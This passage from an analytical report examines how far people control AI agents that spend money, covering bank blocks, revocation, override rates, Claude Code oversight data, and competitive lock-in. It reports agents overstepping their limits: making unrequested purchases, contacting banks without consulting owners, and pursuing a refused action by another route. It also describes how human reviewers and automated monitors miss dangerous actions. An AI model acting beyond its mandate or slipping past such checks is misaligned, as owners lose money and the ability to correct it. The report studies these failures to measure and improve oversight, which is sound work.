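Newer rules could change how responsibility is allocated. OvationCXM, a software vendor, describes a federal bill called the AI AGENT Act of 2026, which would define a class of AI systems that a person or business has explicitly authorized to represent it. That definition might strengthen an owner's claim to use an agent when a bank objects, but it would not by itself settle who pays for an agent's mistake. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* still described responsibility for unintended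 payments as unresolved. This is compatible with the Mondaq alert, because the law sets a fairly clear default between customer and bank, while the agents' developers have not settled what share they will bear.

### Banks that turn agents away

Banks, as well as owners, can stop an agent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on October 22 that major US banks were finding third-party agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, although most banks' rules require people to log in themselves. Morgan Stanley had begun to block such agents, according to her unnamed sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

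The sources also described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. These reports bear most directly on loss of control, but the evidence for them is thin. Mills reported that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's actions, so a customer may have requested an action that looked independent to the bank. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the agents were largely following instructions and were not draining accounts. The article's example of an unapproved action was an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

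No one has established that customers lost money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed losses in the Axios report or in a follow-up by Reuters, whose two sources confirmed the restrictions. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* found none in the Axios report either. The known numbers of attempts are also small. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocked attempts by major agents, including Meta's assistant Muse, in the "tens and twenties" each week.

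The reports do show that a third party, here a bank, can block an agent its customer has authorized. That counts somewhat against the idea that people in general are losing control of AI spending, since people at the banks decided to keep agents away from money and seem largely able to do so. But it is little evidence that owners are in charge. A customer who wanted an agent to move savings into a better account has less control after the block, because the bank has overruled the customer's decision.

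Banks have good reasons to restrict outside AI agents, but they also have commercial ones. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said letting in just any outside agent would be too risky for clients and the bank. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes that agents could also move customers' idle cash to accounts elsewhere that pay more interest, which would deprive banks of a cheap source of funds. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping tool, called Smart Cash. A bank that offers its own agent while blocking outside ones controls whether competitors can serve its customers' accounts.

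Most banks are willing to let approved outside tools read balances, or are moving that way. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* describes a product from the security company BioCatch that lets the customer decide. It detects an agent in a banking session and asks the customer whether they authorized it. If the customer says yes, BioCatch passes its approval to the bank. This check would also give customers who had forgotten about an agent a chance to withdraw its access.

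### Where revocation fails

Forgotten permissions are probably the most ordinary problem. An owner may approve a monthly purchase for a year, stop using the agent in March and keep paying until December. The owner could revoke the mandate at any time but has forgotten that it exists. AP2 recommends short mandates and notifications for this reason, though both require the owner's attention and so make the agent less convenient. Few people would call this a loss of control if the owner can stop the payments on noticing them, although stopping them doesn't recover the money already spent.

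A shared password is harder to withdraw because it doesn't identify the agent. When an agent logs in as the customer, the bank may not be able to tell them apart, and it has no separate permission to cancel. The customer must instead change the password, which also locks out every other tool that uses it, and may have to end open sessions too. Even if the bank blocks the agent from its website, the agent still has the password and can use it to log in anywhere else the customer has reused it.

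Revoking an agent's access may not stop a thief who has copied its key. Someone who copies both an AP2 mandate and the agent's key can sign purchases as the agent until the mandate expires or a payment company refuses them. When a mandate relies on a signing key that belongs to the agent's provider, AP2 requires the provider to keep that key away from the agent, since an agent that could use it freely might approve its own spending. If someone copies the key to a stablecoin wallet, changing a password won't disable the copy, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

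In all these cases someone could stop the payments if they knew what was wrong and acted in time. That may not be true of a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules. Only some have an administrator who can pause or amend them. If the owner has only allowed the program to draw on a wallet, they can usually cancel the allowance or empty the wallet. But if the owner has paid money into a program that nobody can change and that has no way to withdraw it, the payments continue until the rules end them or the money runs out, even if the owner, the provider and a court all agree that they should stop. The loss is limited to what the program holds, unless another agent has a mandate to keep refilling it.

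## What revocation and override rates reveal about human control

An owner who can stop an agent within seconds may still almost never do it. The override rate is the number of an agent's decisions that owners reject or reverse, divided by the number they could have rejected or reversed. If a company's agents place 2,000 orders that staff could cancel, and staff cancel 30, the override rate is 1.5%. The monthly revocation rate is the number of mandates that owners withdraw during a month, divided by the number in force when the month began. If the company starts the month with 50 mandates and withdraws one, the revocation rate is 2%.

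Revocation and override rates both depend on the choice of denominator. Gomes and McPeak give two figures in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* for a program that reviews the actions of agents in the coding tool Cursor. The program blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Neither figure is a share of everything the agents do, because most actions are never sent to the program for review. A shop could similarly lower its override rate by counting each item in a basket as a separate decision.

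The numerator of an override rate can also mislead, because it may include refusals that did not change the outcome. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several of an agent's requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. If an owner refused a printer from two suppliers and the agent then bought the same printer from a third, a simple count would show two overrides even though the owner still had the unwanted printer. It is better to count a decision as overridden only if the outcome stays reversed.

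### The same rate from opposite causes

Even with careful counting, the override rate combines two quantities that point in different directions:

override rate = share of decisions the owner would reject × chance that the owner notices and acts

The first quantity, how often the owner would reject the agent's decisions after examining them properly, describes how well the agent serves its owner. The second, the catch rate, describes how well the owner supervises the agent.

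Suppose two companies' agents each make 100,000 purchases. At the first company, 1% of the purchases are bad and the staff catch 13.6% of those. At the second, only 0.136% are bad and the staff catch all of them. Both companies cancel 136 purchases, an override rate of 0.136%, but the first pays for 864 bad purchases and the second pays for none. The companies have the same formal authority, but the first has much less real authority over what its agents buy.

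A rise or fall in the override rate is just as ambiguous, so someone has to measure one of the two quantities separately.

### What users do as they gain experience

Some of the best public data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

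Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the decline in approvals doesn't by itself show that they supervised it less. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concluded that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

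The change has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so new users who never changed the settings would look cautious. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

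Not every interruption is an override. An owner may stop a shopping agent because it has already found the right kettle, which doesn't mean rejecting its choice. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

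Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence on whether people intervene less because the agent has improved or because they are paying less attention. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic relied on Claude, the model behind the agent, to judge which tasks succeeded.

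Monitoring an agent and intervening when needed also works better for software than for shopping. A programmer can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails. An owner who interrupts an agent just after it makes a final stablecoin payment is too late to stop the payment. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

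### How often people catch a dangerous command

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. An earlier, undated Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But when the agent shows users a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that the same people supervise differently depending on what they are asked to judge. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission request may show only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information about what would happen,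 with some reports involving both. A payment request names a price and a seller, so owners may find it easier to judge than a line of code. But people often reject a plan just to ask for a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Anthropic tested how often people let dangerous requests through. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model decides whether each risky action may proceed. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

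The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. If an agent's error rate stayed at 1% while its owner's catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the override rate would drop from 0.17% to 0.05%. A manager who saw only that 70% drop could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) centrally argues that reviewing more decisions can make the important ones less safe, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as their workload grows. Suppose a purchasing manager reviews the 20 largest of an agent's 500 daily orders and catches 17% of the bad ones. If the company sends all 500 to the same manager and the catch rate falls to 5%, the override count will rise, but the manager will stop fewer of the large bad orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus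 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's response to a US government consultation, which proposed sending human reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

The 13.6% catch rate comes from testers reviewing computer commands, not from shoppers or even programmers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command destroyed something. People spending their own money would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. A destructive command may also be harder for a tester to recognize than an order for 400 chairs would be for an owner.

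Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish. It sells Claude Code, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default, which lets the agent work longer without a person present. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that the check is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to prompt injection.

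Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

Dividing an observed override rate by a catch rate measured elsewhere can give a misleading error rate, as the permission data also show. Users reject 3% of requests. If every rejection were a caught error and users caught only 13.6% of errors, about 22% of all requests would be ones the user ought to refuse, which is implausible for an agent that people keep using. More likely, users reject many harmless requests because they have changed their minds or prefer another method, or they catch more errors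 in their own work than the testers did in someone else's.

### Purchases that nobody requested

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a smaller experiment that did involve spending, without institutional or employer sponsorship. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included buying $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

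One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but 12 of them approved the insurance and 11 approved the lounge pass. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the others to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. Owners can therefore still approve a questionable purchase after software flags it.

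A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who judged every action, although they saw fewer requests. Of the 35 participants, 31 chose "ask" for spending, which put off the decision until the agent was about to buy something. Of those 31, 19 then approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass. Yan could not determine why this group approved more. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so the difference did not show up in their own reports.

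Some of these approvals may have been sincere. When asked, a traveller can decide that $25 for a lounge is a good idea, but Yan labelled the purchase as overreach because the task did not call for it, whatever the participant wanted. The experiment can't separate sincere approvals from those clicked without thinking, and participants could approve spending more freely because no real money was at stake.

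The experiment also exposes something the simple formula leaves out, which is that owners sometimes refuse purchases they need. The people who judged every action refused 5.9% of the required ones. A fuller version of the formula adds a second term:

override rate = (bad share × catch rate) + (good share × rate of mistaken refusals)

In Yan's simulated day, mistaken refusals made up only about 13% of all refusals, because so many of the actions were unrequested. If the same people supervised an agent that made only 1% bad decisions, they would refuse about 6.4% of its decisions, and around nine in ten of those refusals would be mistakes. A high override rate can therefore come from owners mistakenly blocking a good agent's decisions.

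### When software does the checking

If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and software catches 89%, an owner has good reason to let the software do the checking. It is less clear whether the owner then has more control or less. Anthropic's experiment provides enough detail to calculate how the override rate would change. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 800 that the testers approved, the testers refused only six that the check allowed, and 110 would have passed both. The table applies those proportions to 100,000 commands, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and ignores mistaken refusals.

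| Who checks | Stopped by software | Stopped by a person | Not stopped | Human override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0 | 136 | 864 | 0.136% |
| Software | 890 | 0 | 110 | 0% |
| Software, then a person | 890 | 6 | 104 | 0.006% |

Adding the software cuts the number of dangerous commands that get through by about seven-eighths, but it also cuts the human override rate by more than 95%. Someone who saw only the override rate might conclude that people had almost stopped supervising. The last row also relies on the optimistic assumption that the person stays just as attentive, when they might pay less attention if they knew that software had already approved every command they saw.

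A mandate with a $200 limit is an automated check too, and few would deny it is a form of human control. The owner picks the number, and the software applies it the same way each time. Auto mode has more discretion, because it has to judge whether an action falls within what the user meant. Anthropic says it writes the fixed instructions for interpreting a user's permission. Users can edit the defaults for what the check should trust, what it should block, and which exceptions apply. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve a person.

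That makes auto mode more like a human deputy than a spending limit, because it can misread instructions. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which its agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17%. In most of the misses the developers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. An agent's purchases would raise the same problem. "Get us ready for the conference" might or might not cover four hotel rooms, and a checker that is very good at detecting fraud could still misjudge that. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

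An automated checker is a means of human control if the owner decides what it should stop and can find out when it fails. An owner who accepts the defaults and never looks at the results has handed much of the real authority to the provider, even if the results are excellent. When one company supplies both the agent and the checker, a mistake or policy change at that company can affect both at once. A bank's spending limit or a checker from another company would give the owner some protection.

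The move to automated checking also makes the February figures hard to repeat. When users had to switch approvals off themselves, that choice was some evidence of their trust in the agent. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's consumer and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later release that extends this default to every plan. A rise in unapproved actions since then may show only that people keep the default.

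### What subscriptions reveal about low revocation

A low revocation rate, like a low override rate, is ambiguous because owners may want their mandates to continue or may have forgotten about them. It is unclear whether any bank, card network or wallet company publishes a revocation rate for agents' mandates. Ordinary subscriptions are a useful comparison because they also keep taking money until somebody cancels.

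*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large US card network to see how many subscribers to ten popular services would leave if they had to think about it. When a card expires or its owner loses it, the replacement has new details, which the customer usually has to give to each service. Customers who do nothing then lose the subscription, whereas before the replacement they would have kept it.

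The share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by an average of 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, and by 8 points a month around a card replacement. Replacing a card doesn't make a newspaper or streaming service any worse, so many of those who left had probably been paying for something they no longer valued. Customers switching to another card is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because Einav and colleagues found that grocery and petrol purchases on the same accounts recovered fully after the replacement.

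They then estimated how inattentive subscribers would have to be to produce this pattern. In their model, a subscriber has a fixed probability of considering the subscription in any given month. Those who consider it cancel if the service is worth less to them than its price, and the rest renew automatically. The estimated probability averaged 0.18 across the ten services, or about once every five and a half months, and ranged from about 0.04 to 0.50. If subscribers had considered the matter every month, the average subscription to one service would have lasted 3.9 months instead of 14.2, and to another, 20.4 months instead of 23.8.

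A second model fits the data about equally well. It assumes that subscribers are attentive every month but find it a nuisance to cancel, or to renew after a card replacement. Einav and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, though they think inattention is probably more important. A reminder would help an agent's owner who had forgotten a mandate, but not one who knew about it and found cancelling too tiresome. In both cases, a low revocation rate would overstate how many owners want their agents to keep spending.

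People may notice an agent's purchases more than their subscriptions. A subscription usually charges the same amount each month, whereas an agent's spending varies and may result in deliveries. A company's accountants may also review the agent's spending. But an agent that renews software licences or buys small amounts of data could be as easy to forget as a streaming service, and its owner may have set it up to avoid thinking about these purchases.

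Expiring mandates could serve the same purpose as expiring cards. Suppose 1% of owners revoke a mandate in an ordinary month, but 30% let it lapse when they have to renew it. Many of those lapsed mandates were probably unwanted for some time, although some owners will have finished the task and others will have missed the notice. Those who missed the notice should soon start again. In the subscription data, about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more later returned. To help distinguish unwanted mandates from finished tasks, a payment company could ask randomly chosen owners to renew early and compare them with owners it didn't ask.

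Forced renewals would also fix part of the problem they measure. In the inattention model, requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue sellers gain from inattentive customers. Renewing too often would cause the kind of fatigue that affected Anthropic's testers, so a choice every six or twelve months is probably more useful than a weekly one.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

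For overrides, an owner can plant bad orders, as the LessWrong post suggested, while making sure that none reaches a seller. The share of planted orders that reviewers refuse is an estimate of the catch rate. Dividing the share of the agent's own orders that reviewers correctly refuse by this catch rate then estimates what share of its orders are bad.

Suppose a company's agents place 10,000 orders in a month, and its reviewers refuse 20 that turn out to be bad. The company also plants 200 bad orders as a test, and the reviewers refuse 50 of them, or 25%. If they catch real bad orders at the same rate, the agents placed about 80 and the company paid for about 60. The company could not have estimated those 60 from the override rate alone, which was 0.2% excluding the planted orders.

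Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. With 50 caught out of 200, the true rate is probably between about 19% and 31%. If the company had planted only 20 and caught five, the range would be about 9% to 49%, which is too wide to be of much use. A household that buys a dozen things a month could never plant enough errors, but its bank or wallet company could run the test across many customers who had agreed to it.

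Planted errors also have to be things the owner would certainly refuse. Yan's lounge pass would be a poor choice because some owners would pay for it. An order for a product the company has banned, or a second copy of yesterday's invoice, would be better. Some errors should also be harder to spot than others. If the planted orders are absurd and the real bad orders are only 15% too expensive, reviewers will catch far more of the planted ones, and the company will underestimate how much it is losing.

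How often planted orders appear can also change the result. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so participants soon learned to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command each. This may help explain why Yan's participants caught 59.6% and Anthropic's testers 13.6%, though the tasks, people and wording also differed. A company should keep planted orders rare and spread them over the working day, because a test at nine in the morning would miss the decline that comes after 50 requests.

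If the company uses an automated checker, it should run the planted orders through the checker and the reviewers separately, and then through both together. That would show whether the reviewers still catch anything the checker misses, and whether they have become less careful since it was introduced. The company should also record how long a refusal takes and whether the agent then finds another way to make the purchase. The owner or an outside auditor should choose the planted errors, because a provider that wants to advertise a high catch rate has an incentive to choose obvious ones.

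## When competition makes withdrawal too costly

A company that plants bad orders to test its agents may learn that they waste a good deal of money, and keep using them anyway. It can revoke their mandates at any time, perhaps within seconds. But if its rivals buy more cheaply with agents than it could without them, it may not be able to afford to stop using them.

Take a wholesaler of restaurant equipment whose agent compares hundreds of suppliers' prices every night and places the orders. Most of the human buyers have left, and those who remain have lost touch with the suppliers. The warehouse and accounting software takes its data directly from the agent. To go back to human buyers, the wholesaler would have to hire and train them and rewrite its software, and it would still pay more for its stock than rivals whose agents accept discounts within minutes.

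Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect these costs to grow. Companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so trained buyers could become scarce before agents are good at buying. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs.

### One company's decision over a year

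Suppose, with invented figures, that the wholesaler's agent misdirects $3 million over a year by buying from needlessly expensive suppliers. If the wholesaler alone withdrew its agent, it would stop that loss. But it would lose $5 million in margin to rivals that still use agents and spend $2 million rebuilding its purchasing department, so it keeps the agent.

If every wholesaler withdraws at once, they all raise their prices to cover the higher cost of human buyers. None of them loses margin to a rival, so only the $2 million remains, and each company is $1 million better off than if they had all kept their agents.

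| Cost to the company | Keeps the agent | Withdraws alone | All withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected spending | $3m | $0 | $0 |
| Margin lost to rivals | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| Rebuilding | $0 | $2m | $2m |
| Total | $3m | $7m | $2m |

The example assumes that human buyers waste nothing, that customers buy as much at the higher prices, and that no foreign or new competitor enters the market using an agent. If human buyers wasted more than $1 million a year, even joint withdrawal would lose money over one year. A longer period strengthens both results because the company pays for rebuilding only once. Over two years, joint withdrawal would save each company $4 million, but withdrawing alone would cost it $6 million.

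If the lost margin shrinks in proportion to the share of rivals that withdraw, the wholesaler breaks even once 80% of them do, so not every rival has to take part. Getting rivals to keep to the agreement is harder, because a company that secretly kept its agent could undercut the others. It would do better by cheating if this earned it more than $1 million.

The right to revoke does little to restrain an agent in this position. Withdrawing alone would pay off for the wholesaler within a year only if the agent misdirected more than $7 million, over twice the present amount. If the remaining buyers retired and rebuilding cost $4 million, that threshold would rise to $9 million, and joint withdrawal would no longer pay off within a year.

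But withdrawal can also be expensive simply because the agent is very good. If human buyers cost $4 million a year more, then after a joint withdrawal customers would pay $4 million to spare the company a $3 million loss. If human buyers cost only $0.5 million more, and the other $4.5 million is business that would move to rivals, joint withdrawal saves money overall even in the first year. Keeping a profitable agent is consistent with ordinary delegation. The case for lost control is stronger when companies keep agents that they would all prefer to give up together.

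### The speed race in automated trading

Stock markets have already gone through a change like this. People handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, and software now handles nearly all of them. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured one cost of the competition that followed. A trading firm that offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price has to cancel its offer when news changes the share's value. Other firms race to trade at the old price before the cancellation arrives. Because they all see the same news, the fastest firm wins.

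Ordinary market records leave out the losers of these races, because a failed attempt to trade changes nothing on the exchange. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including the failed attempts. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading in these shares. The races work like a tax of roughly half a basis point, or $5 on every $100,000 traded, and the total at stake in the world's stock markets is about $5 billion a year.

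A firm cannot escape the race by slowing down on its own. In the model that Aquilina and colleagues use, a slow firm loses every race over an outdated price it has posted. An exchange could end the race for everyone with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and process them together, so that a lead of a few microseconds is worth nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would reduce by 17% the cost of liquidity, which is roughly what investors lose to the gap between buying and selling prices.

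The wholesalers' problem has the same structure, since each firm has to keep up although all of them could do without the race. But the $5 billion figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and it measures the prize firms compete for, not how much one firm would lose by dropping out. Batch auctions would remove the reward for a tiny advantage in speed without bringing back human traders. They would keep the computers, which have made trading cheaper on the whole. In 2021 regulators still had no broad consensus on what to do, so knowing of a joint remedy had not been enough to bring it about.

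### Knight Capital and the duty to have controls

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its own software in time. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Shortly before August 1, a technician updated only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. The eighth still held old code that no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders for requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and its eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

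Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block an order. Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to make the same error.

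The Knight case is weak evidence that competition traps companies, because the SEC did not suggest in its order that Knight stayed connected for fear of losing business to rivals. It is better evidence of a more practical kind of dependence. Knight had the right to disconnect its software at any moment, but its staff had never decided when to do so or how to find out what was wrong.

Regulators had already tried to prevent such accidents. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a market access rule requiring brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset credit and capital limits and catch erroneous or duplicate orders. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule and required it to pay for an independent review of its software changes, order limits and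 incident response.

A rule like this weakens the competitive reason for skimping on controls, because rivals have to pay for them too. It also restores some control to people without requiring them to approve each trade. But Knight's staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that the controls met the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router failed.

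### When AI services suddenly stopped

When customers lose an AI service without choosing to, what they do next is evidence of how much they depend on it. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the order at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Anthropic cut off every customer from both models because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By 9:59 p.m., according to the newsletter article *Grounded*, requests to the two models returned errors that directed users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after roughly 18 days.

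Opus 4.8 was therefore available as a substitute the same evening, at least for work it could do. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software first had to find where they used it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that they check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, then disable or reroute whatever still called the suspended models.

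Most users seem to have carried on with other models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Users sent about 29 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in the week of Fable 5's release and about 32 trillion in each of the next two weeks. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, although its traffic shrank by only about 5%. The suspension does not fully explain this shift, because the Chinese company Z.ai released a strong competing model, GLM-5.2, on June 16. OpenRouter's customers had also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

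The suspension was a mild test in another respect. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) points out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for most companies to rebuild their work around it. Neehar Pathare, who runs the security company 63SATS Cybertech, gave a more alarming account in Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*. He said that Indian companies had to go back to older tools and manual code reviews, and that fixing security flaws would take weeks instead of hours. He has an interest in the subject and gave no measurements. He also described companies that were still designing systems around the models, so his claim is more a forecast than a report of lost work.

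Trading records from the Ethereum blockchain show the effects of shorter stops more precisely. *AIDA* (2026) uses a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI companies and covers about 21 months of trading. During OpenAI's outages, traders released new private arbitrage programs, which profit from price differences, at 68% of the usual rate (the plausible range is 48% to 94%). Releases rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running still made 99% of their usual trades during outages, counting those at all the AI companies.

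This is probably because people use AI to write these programs, which then run on fixed code. A company's purchasing could work the same way. Orders might continue through an outage even though nobody on the staff could change what the system buys. A company that measured only interrupted orders would miss this.

Evidence about office work is more limited. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers for four days without language models and found gaps in how they worked. It also describes a November 2025 failure at the internet company Cloudflare that disrupted ChatGPT and other services, and news reports that stressed how much workers had come to rely on it.

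Losing AI seems to have mattered less in 2023, when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) of 36,000 users of the software site GitHub. Without ChatGPT, experienced developers were about as productive as before, apart from small delays in simple tasks such as debugging, and less experienced developers produced more and better work. *Beyond Code* (2025) adds that developers closed noticeably fewer issues, which are reported bugs and requests. But these developers had lost a chatbot that was only a few months old, a much smaller loss than an agent that runs a purchasing department. If researchers repeated the study's measurements at each new outage, larger losses each time would be good evidence of growing dependence.

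None of this evidence shows how long a company took to hand purchasing back from an agent to people. Most of Fable 5's customers could switch to another model, and the Ethereum programs kept trading.

### Ways out of the trap

Davidson, who also argues that people will keep owning the capital, expects those in charge to see such a trap and avoid it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he notes that only a few states and large AI companies lead the field. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can refuse to cooperate with a rival that has cheated. Governments can also regulate companies, and truthful AI systems could warn everyone what they stand to lose.

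His argument works better for AI developers than for the companies that use their agents. An industry may have thousands of buyers, most of which never deal with one another. Competition law would also hinder them, because rivals that agree to give up a cheaper method and raise their prices look very much like a cartel. Even among a small number of developers, coordination may fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that voluntary pauses by the industry cannot end the AI race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance.

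A regulator could require every wholesaler to keep enough human buyers to place essential orders, which the wholesalers cannot agree to do themselves. All of them would then bear the cost, as brokers do under the market access rule, and none would lose margin to a domestic rival for complying. Foreign companies outside the rule could still undercut them. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing the government. A rule would therefore be easier to pass while few companies depend on agents.

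In many cases the wholesaler can switch to a better agent instead of bringing back human buyers. If the change costs $1 million and the new agent misdirects $0.5 million a year, the wholesaler saves $1.5 million in the first year without losing any margin to rivals. The threat of switching also puts more pressure on a provider than a threat to bring back human buyers. Bringing them back would cost the wholesaler $7 million, so the provider has little reason to believe that threat.

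The ordinary-delegation reading may require only that companies can switch agents, since a company that dismisses its accountant normally hires another. But a company that switches agents remains just as dependent on agents in general. If all the good agents favoured the same expensive suppliers, or one outage took them all down, being able to switch would not help. Gartner makes a similar distinction in its advice on Fable 5, telling companies to separate processes that can move to another model from those that depended on the best model available and may have to "fail back" to humans.

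### Shutdown drills and recovery times

A company can measure its dependence on AI agents by switching them off for a few days and recording how long it takes to resume buying. It should separately test switching to another agent and returning to human buyers, because success in one test is little evidence of success in the other.

Suppose the wholesaler normally places 1,000 orders a day, of which 150 are essential to keep its customers supplied. On the first day of a drill, the staff manage 60 orders, and by the fourth day they manage 200. Essential orders therefore take four days to recover, so the company knows it needs about four days of spare stock. It can survive and bargain with its provider even if the staff never get back to 1,000 orders a day.

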